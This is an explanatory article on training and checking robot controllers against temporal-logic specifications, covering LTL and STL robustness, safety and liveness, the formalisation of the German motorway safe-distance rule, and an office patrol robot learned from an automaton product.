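# Learning Robot Policies under Formal Specifications, and Why the Specification Must Come First

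## Policies, specifications and what it means to check one against the other

Learning under formal specifications is a branch of robotics in which engineers use a mathematical language to specify what a robot must do, then train or check its controller against that specification. It combines machine learning, which supplies controllers that improve with data, and formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that hardware and software behave as intended. Amir Pnueli proposed the best known of these languages, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for verifying computer programs. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic, which handles measured quantities such as speed and distance.

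Roboticists first used these languages for controllers with no learned parts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes the newer interest in them to deep neural networks, which now control many robots well but are hard to interpret and generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data. The task for such a network is usually specified by a numerical reward or a set of demonstrations, neither of which guarantees what the robot will do.

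### States, policies and rewards

The *state* of a robot and its surroundings describes their condition at a given moment. For a wheeled robot in a warehouse, it might include the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and the positions of people nearby. The robot takes an *action*, such as a motor command, and the state changes. A *policy* is the rule, usually computed by a neural network, by which the robot chooses its next action from what it observes. A robot that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states, called its *trajectory*. Because wheels slip and people move around, the same policy started twice from the same spot can produce different trajectories. A policy therefore determines a probability distribution over trajectories, and any claim about what the policy does is a claim about that distribution.

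The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

*Reinforcement learning* is the search for a good policy when the algorithm does not know the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm can interact with the world in only two ways. It can reset the robot to a starting state, or it can take one action and observe the state that follows. Both operations may run in a simulator or on the robot itself. After enough repetitions, the algorithm has learned, for example, that a certain action leads to the goal about half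 the time.

A *reward function* tells the algorithm what to aim for by giving it a number $r_t$ at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less; with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected discounted sum:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

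A *specification* $\varphi$ is a condition that every trajectory $\tau$ either satisfies, written $\tau \models \varphi$, or does not. With a specification in hand an engineer can drop the reward and look for the policy most likely to satisfy it:

$$\max_\pi \; \Pr(\tau \models \varphi)$$

Or the engineer can keep both, and maximise reward subject to the specification:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau \models \varphi$$

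*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) takes this last approach. The specification defines what counts as doing the task, such as which waypoints the robot must reach and which obstacles it must avoid, and the reward ranks the ways of doing it, for instance by energy use.

"Subject to" has more than one meaning in this literature. Shah and colleagues first narrow the field to the policies with the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, then look for the one with the most reward. If that probability is 0.8, a policy that violates the formula one time in five qualifies. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that every trajectory satisfy the specification, including those the robot produces while it is still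 learning. In one example, a drone earns reward for flying over areas under surveillance, but from the first training episode it must also return to a charger at regular intervals, because otherwise somebody has to step in before training can continue. The method assumes that the drone moves in a simple way and that its designers know limits on its speed and on the disturbances that push it about.

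Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for satisfying the formula, added to the ordinary reward, has the same effect, provided there is a clear gap between the policies that do best on the formula and all the others. How large the bonus must be depends on the size of that gap, which engineers seldom know, so they tune it by hand. Policies trained this way often ignore the formula altogether, because the ordinary reward comes early and often while the bonus comes only after a long and exact sequence of actions.

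### A running total and a verdict on the whole

Reward is summed step by step, while satisfaction of a specification is judged over a whole trajectory. Ranking policies by reward can give the opposite order from ranking them by satisfaction.

Jothimurugan and colleagues have a small example. From the start, one action takes the robot to the goal with probability one half and to a dead end with probability one half. Another action takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves on to the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Let the specification be "eventually reach the goal". The gamble satisfies it with probability 0.5. Waiting satisfies it with probability 1, because the robot gets through in the end however small $\varepsilon$ is. Now forget the specification and pay a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends at the goal. The two choices are worth

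$$\text{gamble: } \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gamble has a value of 4.5 and waiting about 0.74. A perfect reward-maximiser therefore gambles, and half the time it never arrives. Waiting has the higher value only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds one ninth.

Discounting causes this problem because it makes the reward depend on when the robot reaches the goal, while the specification requires only that it eventually does. Changing the discount factor moves the crossover point but does not remove it. More generally, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing a discounted reward fixed without knowledge of the transition probabilities does not always produce a policy that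 maximizes the probability of eventually reaching the goal.

If the specification has a deadline, so that satisfaction depends only on the first $H$ steps, an engineer can give a reward of 1 at step $H$ when the trajectory satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. Maximising expected reward is then the same as maximising the probability of satisfaction. But this reward depends on everything that happened up to step $H$, while an ordinary reward function takes only the current state and action as input.

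That restriction matters even for very simple errands. Suppose a robot must go to a place $t$ and then come back to $s$. Halfway between them, a step towards $s$ is right only if the robot has already been to $t$. The robot's position and action are the same whether or not it has, so a reward that depends only on those must be the same too. A reward that depends on the past is called *non-Markovian*. *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that tasks in temporal logic routinely produce such rewards, and that classical reinforcement learning methods do not apply to them directly. The learner needs some memory of how much of the task has been completed.

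### Linear temporal logic

A state may be a long list of numbers, while a logical formula is built from propositions that are true or false. A *labelling function* takes each state and returns the set of basic propositions that are true there, such as "in the loading bay" or "holding a box", and so turns a trajectory into a sequence of such sets. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for this kind of learning, computes a mobile robot's labels by comparing its position with marked regions, and a robot arm's labels from contact data. The specification is checked against these labels, so if the function marks a corridor as empty while someone is standing in it, a trajectory can satisfy "never enter an occupied corridor" even though the robot drives into that person.

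Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the familiar *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *implies* (→), and adds four operators about time.

| Operator | True at a given step if | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| next, X p | p is true one step later | X motors_off: the motors are off at the next step |
| always, G p | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the robot never hits anything |
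| eventually, F p | p is true now or at some later step | F docked: the robot reaches its dock sooner or later |
| until, p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | ¬enter U permission: the robot stays out of the room until it has permission |

Jothimurugan and colleagues specify a warehouse robot's task as "eventually $g$ and always not $o$", where $g$ is the target location and $o$ is an obstacle. "Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) can be nested to express more complex tasks. G F charger means that at every moment the robot will eventually visit the charger, so it keeps returning forever. F G charger means that the robot eventually reaches the charger and stays there.

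The placement of brackets can change what a formula requires. Shah and colleagues give F(y) ∧ X F(r) as the formula for reaching a yellow region and then a red one. Under the standard meaning of the operators, a robot that crosses red first, reaches yellow afterwards and never returns to red also satisfies it, because the two halves of the formula are separate requirements. F(y ∧ X F r) enforces the order by requiring a visit to red after the visit to yellow. The mistake doesn't affect their results, but a policy can fully satisfy a formula with this kind of mistake and still visit the regions in the wrong order.

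### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Requirements such as "keep at least a metre away" and "dock within thirty seconds" set numerical bounds on distance and time. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses these bounds by using comparisons as its basic propositions, such as $d \ge 1.0$ for a clearance $d$ in metres, and by attaching a time window to each temporal operator. For example, $\mathsf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\text{docked}$ is true if the robot docks within the next thirty seconds.

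STL also assigns each trajectory a number, its *robustness*, that measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a software library for computing robustness, gives the rules. The robustness of a single comparison is the measured value minus the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest number over its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

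Suppose a robot measures its clearance three times and gets 1.4, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, against a threshold of 1.0 metre. The margins are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, so

$$\rho(\text{always } d \ge 1.0) = \min(0.4,\,-0.1,\,0.2) = -0.1$$
$$\rho(\text{eventually } d \ge 1.0) = \max(0.4,\,-0.1,\,0.2) = 0.4$$

The robot violated the "always" formula by ten centimetres at its worst moment and satisfied the "eventually" formula by forty centimetres. A positive score means the formula is satisfied, and a negative score means it is violated. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a score of zero as inconclusive, which is sensible because the formula's negation also scores zero.

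The extra information in a robustness value is useful to a learner and to an engineer. Yamaguchi and colleagues plot two responses of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One passes with robustness 0.048, a narrow margin that a pass/fail result would not show, and the other fails with −0.198.

Robustness has limitations, though. Under "always", only the worst moment counts, so clearances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 metres score the same −0.1 as the series above. When robustness is computed from samples, it misses anything that happens between them. It also measures the smallest change that would flip the verdict, which may not be the change an engineer has in mind. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider the rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one recording, the request never reaches 3, so the rule holds with robustness +1 although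 the system granted nothing. Similarly, a robot arm that must stop when a person enters its cell trivially satisfies that rule on a day when nobody enters. In a second recording, the request reaches 3 and the grant falls 2 short, but robustness is only −1 because a slightly weaker request would not have required a grant. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs and judges the system only on its outputs, which gives the second recording a robustness of −2.

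### Automata, safety and liveness

The memory a learner needs can be very small. An *automaton* is a finite machine that reads the labels of a trajectory one step at a time and records progress. For "go to $t$, then back to $s$", three internal states are enough: $t$ still to visit, $s$ still to visit, and finished. Once the automaton's state is part of the robot's state, reward can again depend on the present alone. The office patrol robot described later learns this way. For tasks that never finish, the usual choice is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an endless trajectory if reading it takes the automaton through some accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton that reads endless sequences, so software can do the translation.

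Specifications differ in what can count as evidence that they have been violated. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) describes a *safety* property as one stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a *liveness* property as one stipulating that some "good thing" does. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the exact definition of safety, which is that every violating trajectory has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Never collide" is a safety property because nothing the robot does after a collision can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, so a robot that must eventually dock and has not docked after a year may still do so.

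Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider show how to split any property that a Büchi automaton describes into a safety part and a liveness part that are together equivalent to the original. For example, "stay out until you have permission" has a safety part, that the robot never enters before it has permission, and a liveness part, that permission eventually comes. The robot controls only the first.

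A finite recording can refute "never collide" but cannot establish it for all time. The reverse is true of "eventually dock", and no finite recording can establish or refute "keep returning to the charger for ever". With a time limit, a recording can refute a docking requirement, because a robot that has not docked after thirty seconds has permanently violated "dock within thirty seconds". The requirement therefore behaves as a safety property, which is one reason why practical robot specifications so often carry deadlines.

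### What a positive answer entitles one to believe

A policy cannot be checked against a specification on its own, because the same steering commands can be safe on a dry floor and dangerous on a wet one. The check has to cover the *closed loop*, which is the policy together with the robot and surroundings it acts on. Engineers have several methods for doing this, which differ in what a positive result establishes.

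*Synthesis* starts from the specification and constructs a controller that meets it. If the method is sound, the controller is correct by construction with respect to the model of the world that the method used.

*Verification* takes an existing policy and tries to prove that every trajectory from a stated set of starting states satisfies the specification. For systems with finitely many states, *model checking* does this by exploring all possible behaviours, and ends with either a proof or a trajectory that violates the specification. A proof rules out violations only within the model, so the robot could still fail on a patch of oil that the model left out. Manganaris and colleagues find that the methods that can handle the richest specifications tend to need the strongest assumptions about the environment and the policy, so proving a richer specification often means accepting a less realistic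 model.

*Falsification* looks for a single trajectory that violates the specification. Verification must show that no such trajectory exists, so falsification is much easier in practice because its search need not be exhaustive. Robustness can guide the search, which keeps the conditions that lower the robustness value and stops when it drops below zero. A violating trajectory proves that the policy fails, at least in that simulator. A search that finds none does not prove that the policy satisfies the specification, since the next starting state might have led to a violation.

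*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from estimating the probability of failure. If 1,000 independent runs under representative conditions produce no violation, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails in fewer than about three runs in a thousand. That may be good enough for a warehouse robot, but it is far from a proof. A search that deliberately seeks out failures does not give such a figure unless the analyst corrects for how the search chose its runs.

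*Run-time monitoring* evaluates the specification while the robot is working. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend it, coupled with a safe fallback, for systems too complex to verify beforehand. A positive result covers only the current run so far, and a partial recording may not contain enough data to give a result at all. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) provides a method for handling such recordings. Suppose an arm must stop within five seconds of a person entering its cell. If the arm is still moving after three seconds, it has neither satisfied nor violated the rule. A monitor that waits for a definite result will report the violation at five seconds, too late to prevent it. To intervene sooner, the monitor has to forecast what the arm will do next, and its warning is only as reliable as that forecast.

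## Why a policy cannot be checked until the requirement is written: the motorway safe-distance rule

Verification, falsification and run-time monitoring establish different things, but all compare behaviour with a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and a property $\Phi$ that the system should have, and outputs yes or no.

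For a self-driving car on a motorway, $S$ is the car with its policy, $E$ is the road and the other traffic, and $\Phi$ might be the requirement that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. $S$ and $E$ together form the closed loop. Without $\Phi$, an engineer can still simulate the car and record that it followed a lorry at 18 metres for a minute, but can't tell from the simulation whether 18 metres was enough.

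Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the same task as $E, M \models P$, where $M$ is the system and $P$ the property, and concludes that people can verify AI systems only to the extent that they can formalise what they want. Wing gives transparency and ethics as examples of properties that may resist formalisation. In September 2026, a report that an AI model had used TLA+, a language for specifying software, to find bugs prompted widespread enthusiasm for formal verification. Wayne, who teaches the language, replied in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that nobody can verify a property without first having one.

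### Three meanings of "specification first"

"The specification must come first" can be a claim about logic, about good practice or about dates.

The logical claim is that a verdict needs a specification. It follows directly from the three inputs and is hard to dispute.

In practice, engineers should write the specification before they train the policy. The learning algorithm can then use it, for example as a constraint on the policy. Writing it first also stops engineers from fitting the requirement to what the policy already does. An engineer who has watched a policy follow lorries at 18 metres may be tempted to set the limit at 15. The policy does meet that limit, but only because the engineer chose it with the result in mind. Giving the job to somebody who has never seen the policy also prevents this. Early specifications can still be wrong, however. Wing notes that people often have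 to change the property or the model of the environment during verification, so a ban on later changes would leave mistakes uncorrected.

A policy can be checked only once the specification is written, but the logic does not require the specification to be older than the policy. An engineer can check a policy against a specification written after the policy was trained, just as a building inspector can apply this year's fire code to a house built in 1950. Traffic law provides a real case.

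### From traffic law to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation, in the translation that *SanDRA* (2025) uses, requires a driver to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Drivers and judges can apply this rule, but a program cannot, because the rule does not specify how quickly the driver reacts, how hard either vehicle can brake, or what happens when a third car pushes into the gap. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) call formal monitoring against such wording nearly impossible, because a car's behaviour is given as positions, speeds and accelerations, while the law uses vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance".

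The vagueness has a purpose, because courts must be able to decide cases when evidence is missing, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. An autonomous car records the traffic around it, so its makers can use a more precise rule. They also have a reason to want one, since Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car cannot be responsible for a collision if it provably always satisfies the traffic rules.

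Maierhofer and colleagues first collected the relevant rules from the German regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and the advice of lawyers. Before translating each rule into logic, they rewrote it in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. They then defined the basic predicates, such as "in the same lane", in terms of positions and speeds, and finally combined the predicates into formulas.

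The safe-distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in too close, the car must restore the gap within a time $t_c$, set at three seconds. The rule's formula is written in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. Two of the operators refer to the past. "Once", written O, is true if something held at some moment in a past time window, and "previously", written P, is true if it held one step earlier.

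$$\mathsf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathsf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathsf{P}\,\neg\text{cut-in}\big) \rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Big)$$

The innermost bracket is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when "cut-in" is true but was false one step earlier. The whole formula requires the car to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane that did not start cutting in during the last three seconds.

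The formula is slightly weaker than the sentence it came from, because it places no requirement on the gap for three seconds after a cut-in begins. If the car hits the vehicle cutting in two seconds after the cut-in begins, and the recording ends there, the recording satisfies the formula, although the ordinary-language version requires the car to recover the gap. The driver who cut in may well be to blame for such a crash, and another rule may cover it, but an engineer who relies on this formula alone should know that it allows the crash.

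### One gap, two verdicts

What remains is the predicate "safe distance". Let the follower drive at speed $v_f$ and brake at up to $b_f$, let the leader drive at $v_l$ and brake at up to $b_l$, and let $t_d$ be the follower's reaction time. A vehicle that brakes steadily at $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, and the follower covers another $v_f t_d$ before it starts to brake. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

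$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} + v_f\,t_d$$

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the leader can brake at 10 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s². The leader stops in 45 metres. The follower needs 56.25 metres once its brakes are on. With a reaction time of one second,

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 56.25 - 45 + 30 = 41.25 \text{ m}$$

and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds,

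$$d_{\text{safe}} = 56.25 - 45 + 9 = 20.25 \text{ m}$$

A follower 30 metres behind violates the rule on one reading and satisfies it on the other. Section 4(1) does not specify which reading is correct, so two engineers could check the same policy on the same recording, both claim to be applying German law, and disagree. The choice of reading matters for safety because, if the reaction time is one second and the leader brakes as hard as it can, the car that started 30 metres behind hits it at about 48 km/h.

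The formula also compares only the points where the two cars stop. This is enough if the leader can brake harder than the follower, as Maierhofer and colleagues assume, but it can fail if the follower can brake harder. Suppose the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower at 10 m/s², again from 30 m/s with a one-second reaction time. The follower stops in 75 metres and the leader in 90, so the formula gives a safe distance of −15 metres, which implies that no gap is needed. But the leader slows down while the follower is still reacting, and after two seconds the cars are five metres closer than at the start, so a follower that began four metres behind would already have crashed. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, treat this situation as a separate case in their version of the rule.

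### The formulas applied to recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long. Nearly all of them came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
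| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

We can learn little about the drivers from the perfect scores, since no vehicle in the recordings stopped or turned round and no situation called for an emergency lane. The scores are useful mainly as a sign that the formulas do not raise false alarms.

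The safe-distance figure depends on the values in the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, with maximum braking of 10.0 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. At 30 m/s these values require a gap of only 11.1 metres. More than a third of the drivers failed even this lenient test. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a human driver. A one-second reaction time would have increased the required gap at that speed to 32.1 metres, and the share of drivers who passed would not have risen, because any gap too short for the faster reaction is also too short for the slower one.

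This verdict is valid even though the specification was written after the driving took place. The highD recordings date from 2018 and the formulas from 2020, so the drivers could not have been following the formulas. But they already had to obey section 4(1), the law that the formulas formalise, so it is fair to check their driving against it. The researchers could have calculated compliance with an invented rule just as easily, but the drivers could reasonably have asked why it applied to them.

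Here too, the specification could be fitted to the behaviour, because anyone who has seen the gaps can raise the pass rate by lowering $t_d$. Nothing suggests that Maierhofer and colleagues did this, and they would probably have aimed for a pass rate higher than 63 per cent. A company grading its own car has a stronger incentive to do it, so it matters more that the company records the numbers before the test.

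In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to intersections in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. *SanDRA* uses the safe-distance rule to check driving decisions that a large language model proposes. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues complain that developers typically leave traffic rules implicit in scattered pieces of a car's software, and recommend stating them explicitly in one place. In autumn 2026, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* addressed translating traffic rules from ordinary language into the logic programming language Prolog, and *MakSafe* presented another framework for specifying road safety rules and checking compliance with them.

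Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used the safe-distance rule for training, so the rule had to be written first. Their car plans only two seconds ahead, so it cannot foresee a violation that will occur after 2.1 seconds, even if that violation is already unavoidable. To give it more foresight, they trained a neural network on the rule's robustness to estimate how well the car will comply in the long run from each position it might reach. The planner prefers trajectories that lead to positions with high estimates. The trained network marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky than the formula alone did, including positions to the side from which a car might change lanes. Huang and colleagues show maps of these estimates but do not report how often the car broke the rule, so it is unclear whether the training improved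 compliance.

### Rewards and success rates as substitutes

Many engineers never write a temporal logic formula, and many of their robots work. They can argue that a reward function is already a precise statement of what they want. It exists before training, anyone can compute it on a recording, and unlike a yes-or-no condition, it can express trade-offs, such as how much comfort to give up for a quicker journey. They can also run the robot a thousand times and count successes. On a real robot, that count reflects the effects of worn tyres and oil patches that a formal model leaves out.

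A reward function can sometimes serve as the specification. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then searched for conditions in which it failed. The training reward penalises the controller if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. Because these limits are explicit, the test could reuse them with slightly different thresholds, and nobody had to write a separate requirement. The controller failed on 38 of 1,000 sampled combinations of starting position, rotation, mass and pole length.

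Driving rewards are often less informative. The original reward in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, has one term for speed and one for collisions but none for distance, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds a formula for "a car is in front and too close". Under the original reward, a car that follows another at two metres for ten minutes without crashing earns the same as one that follows at forty metres and the same speed. An engineer can check which of two policies earns more, or whether a policy earns more than some threshold, but cannot tell from the total reward whether the car kept its distance.

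Adding the rule to the reward helps the learner without solving this problem. Huang and colleagues found that they also had to reward progress towards the destination, because otherwise the estimated value of a position fell as the car approached its goal and had less time left to collect reward. They gave robustness a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 8. A car can then lose 0.4 units of robustness, gain 0.5 units of progress and end up with the same total. To find out whether it broke the rule, somebody has to evaluate the formula separately. (There are also theoretical limits on what a reward can express, which a later section takes up.)

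Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, at speeds of up to 10 m/s, well below those of a real motorway. A policy trained on speed and collisions alone completed 8.6 per cent of its two-lane test runs without a crash, while their own method completed all of them. Their method rewards the car for speed only while it satisfies the safe-distance rule, and a separate layer screens out actions that the rule makes unsafe. In a harder test, where other vehicles forced their way into the car's lane, the full method avoided collisions in 92.9 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent for the plain policy. The figure was 38.8 per cent without the screening layer and 87.1 per cent without the rule-based reward, so most of the benefit came from screening actions. Better-tuned weights might have improved the plain policy a good deal, so the experiment is evidence that a written rule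 is useful in training, but it does not show that a plain reward must fail.

Before anyone can calculate a success rate, somebody has to decide what counts as a successful run, and that decision is a specification, whether or not anyone writes it down. Yan and colleagues also tested a method in which a rule-based driver takes over whenever the learned policy is about to do something unsafe. On a task that required the car to leave the motorway at an exit, this method's success rate was 97.8 per cent if the specification is "never collide" and 0.1 per cent if it is "eventually leave at the exit".

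Once success is defined, a requirement can be a rate, for example that the probability of satisfying $\varphi$ is at least 0.99. Wayne points out that statistical properties like this belong to a set of behaviours, not to any single one. The requirement must therefore specify the conditions the runs are drawn from. The method of Yan and colleagues had no collisions in normal three-lane traffic, but it had collisions in 13.4 per cent of runs when other vehicles forced lane changes. Testing only in normal traffic would have been a poor guide to the car's behaviour among aggressive drivers.

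A crash count also misses risks that happen not to end in a crash. Tailgating, for example, is counted only when the vehicle in front brakes hard and the follower hits it. A success rate may be enough for a robot that sorts parcels, where a failure wastes a few seconds and tomorrow's parcels resemble today's, but it cannot be used to determine whether a car obeys section 4(1).

### Components that nobody can specify

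Some components seem impossible to specify. A self-driving car may rely on a neural network to recognise pedestrians, and Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of such a network would be. No one can write down the conditions on pixels that make an image a picture of a person. Wayne similarly argues that a developer who cannot formalise what a bird is cannot prove that an app recognises birds. If a verdict needs a specification and this component cannot have one, the car may seem impossible to verify too.

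Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. The property doesn't mention images or neural networks, but a car with poor enough perception will violate it. They believe specifying the whole system is easier than specifying the component "in many if not most cases".

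Dreossi and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated car that has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate drops below 15 metres. The specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot when it changes lanes. A falsification program varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car, using robustness to guide the search. The search showed that the network fails to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them is orange, so the car changes lanes too late and crashes. It exposed this fault in perception even though nobody had defined what a cone looks like.

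It could do so because the simulator has the cones' positions. Positions were also available in the other tests, from a drone in highD and directly from the simulator in Yan and colleagues' work. A car on the road has to measure distances with its own sensors, and Seshia and colleagues accept that the property has to include the sensors the car uses to check itself. If those sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor reports no violation, as with the person in the corridor marked as empty. Specifying the whole system therefore works best in simulation, or where an independent instrument can measure what happened.

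The example also avoids the difficulty of defining "person" by treating all objects alike. A car that keeps its distance from everything will brake for a plastic bag drifting across the road. If engineers want it to stop for people but drive through bags, the specification needs the word "person" again. Its meaning is settled in a simulator, because somebody placed a person in the scene, but somebody has to look at recordings from real roads and label the images.

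Engineers also cannot tell from a violation by the whole car which component caused it. If they want to test the recogniser separately, they still need some description of what it should do. Seshia and colleagues suggest that an approximate description is enough, and that software could infer it from examples of behaviour.

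## An office patrol robot: learning from a temporal-logic formula

Maierhofer and colleagues used the safe-distance formula to check driving that had already happened. A formula can also take the place of the reward from which a robot learns. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a small building that has two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break room. The robot must visit both offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and go to the break room at least once:

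$$\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,O_1 \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,O_2 \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(C_{\text{busy}} \rightarrow \neg C) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,B$$

$O_1$ is true when the robot is in the first office, $O_2$ when it is in the second office, $C$ when it is in the conference room, and $B$ when it is in the break room. $C_{\text{busy}}$ is true when the conference room is occupied.

### From the formula to an automaton

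The first two parts of the formula need memory, because a visit to office 2 completes a round only if the robot has been to office 1 since the last round ended. A Büchi automaton with three states is enough to record this:

| Automaton state | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start, accepting) | a round has just ended | $q_2$ if the robot is in office 1, otherwise $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | office 1 still to visit | $q_2$ once the robot is in office 1 |
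| $q_2$ | office 2 still to visit | $q_0$ once the robot is in office 2 |

A trajectory satisfies both parts exactly when it takes the automaton through $q_0$ infinitely often.

The rest of the formula adds two states. One is a trap, which the automaton enters permanently if the robot enters an occupied conference room. The other is the initial state, where the automaton stays until the robot has visited the break room. The automaton counts only the rounds completed after that visit, but leaving out earlier rounds doesn't matter because the formula requires infinitely many.

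### From 25 cells to 75 states

Suppose the floor is a grid of 25 cells. Each state of the *product* is a pair made up of a cell and an automaton state, so with the three-state automaton there are 25 × 3 = 75 of them. When the robot acts, the building determines the probability of each next cell $s'$, and the automaton reads that cell's label and moves accordingly:

$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

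Here $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the automaton's table of moves. (The full formula needs 250 states, because the automaton has five states and the model must also record whether the conference room is busy.) The learner receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton enters $q_0$, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the product state, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

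In the example run that Manganaris and colleagues give, the robot starts in the storage room and reaches an office at steps 6, 16, 26 and 36:

| Step | Where the robot is | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | storage room | $q_0 \rightarrow q_1$ | 0 |
| 6 | office 1 | $q_1 \rightarrow q_2$ | 0 |
| 16 | office 2 | $q_2 \rightarrow q_0$ | 1 |
| 17 | leaving office 2 | $q_0 \rightarrow q_1$ | 0 |
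| 26 | office 1 | $q_1 \rightarrow q_2$ | 0 |
| 36 | office 2 | $q_2 \rightarrow q_0$ | 1 |

The robot crosses a cell halfway between the offices around step 11, on the way to office 2, and again around step 21, on the way back. A policy that depends only on the robot's position gives the same action both times, so it cannot send the robot towards office 2 on the first crossing and towards office 1 on the second. In the product, the two crossings correspond to different states, because the automaton is in $q_2$ at step 11 and in $q_1$ at step 21.

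There are two exceptions. If the corridors formed a ring, the robot could visit both offices forever by always moving in the same direction around it. The robot could also choose its direction by coin toss in every cell. It would then reach both offices infinitely often with probability 1, but it would need 100 steps on average to get from one end of a ten-step corridor to the other.

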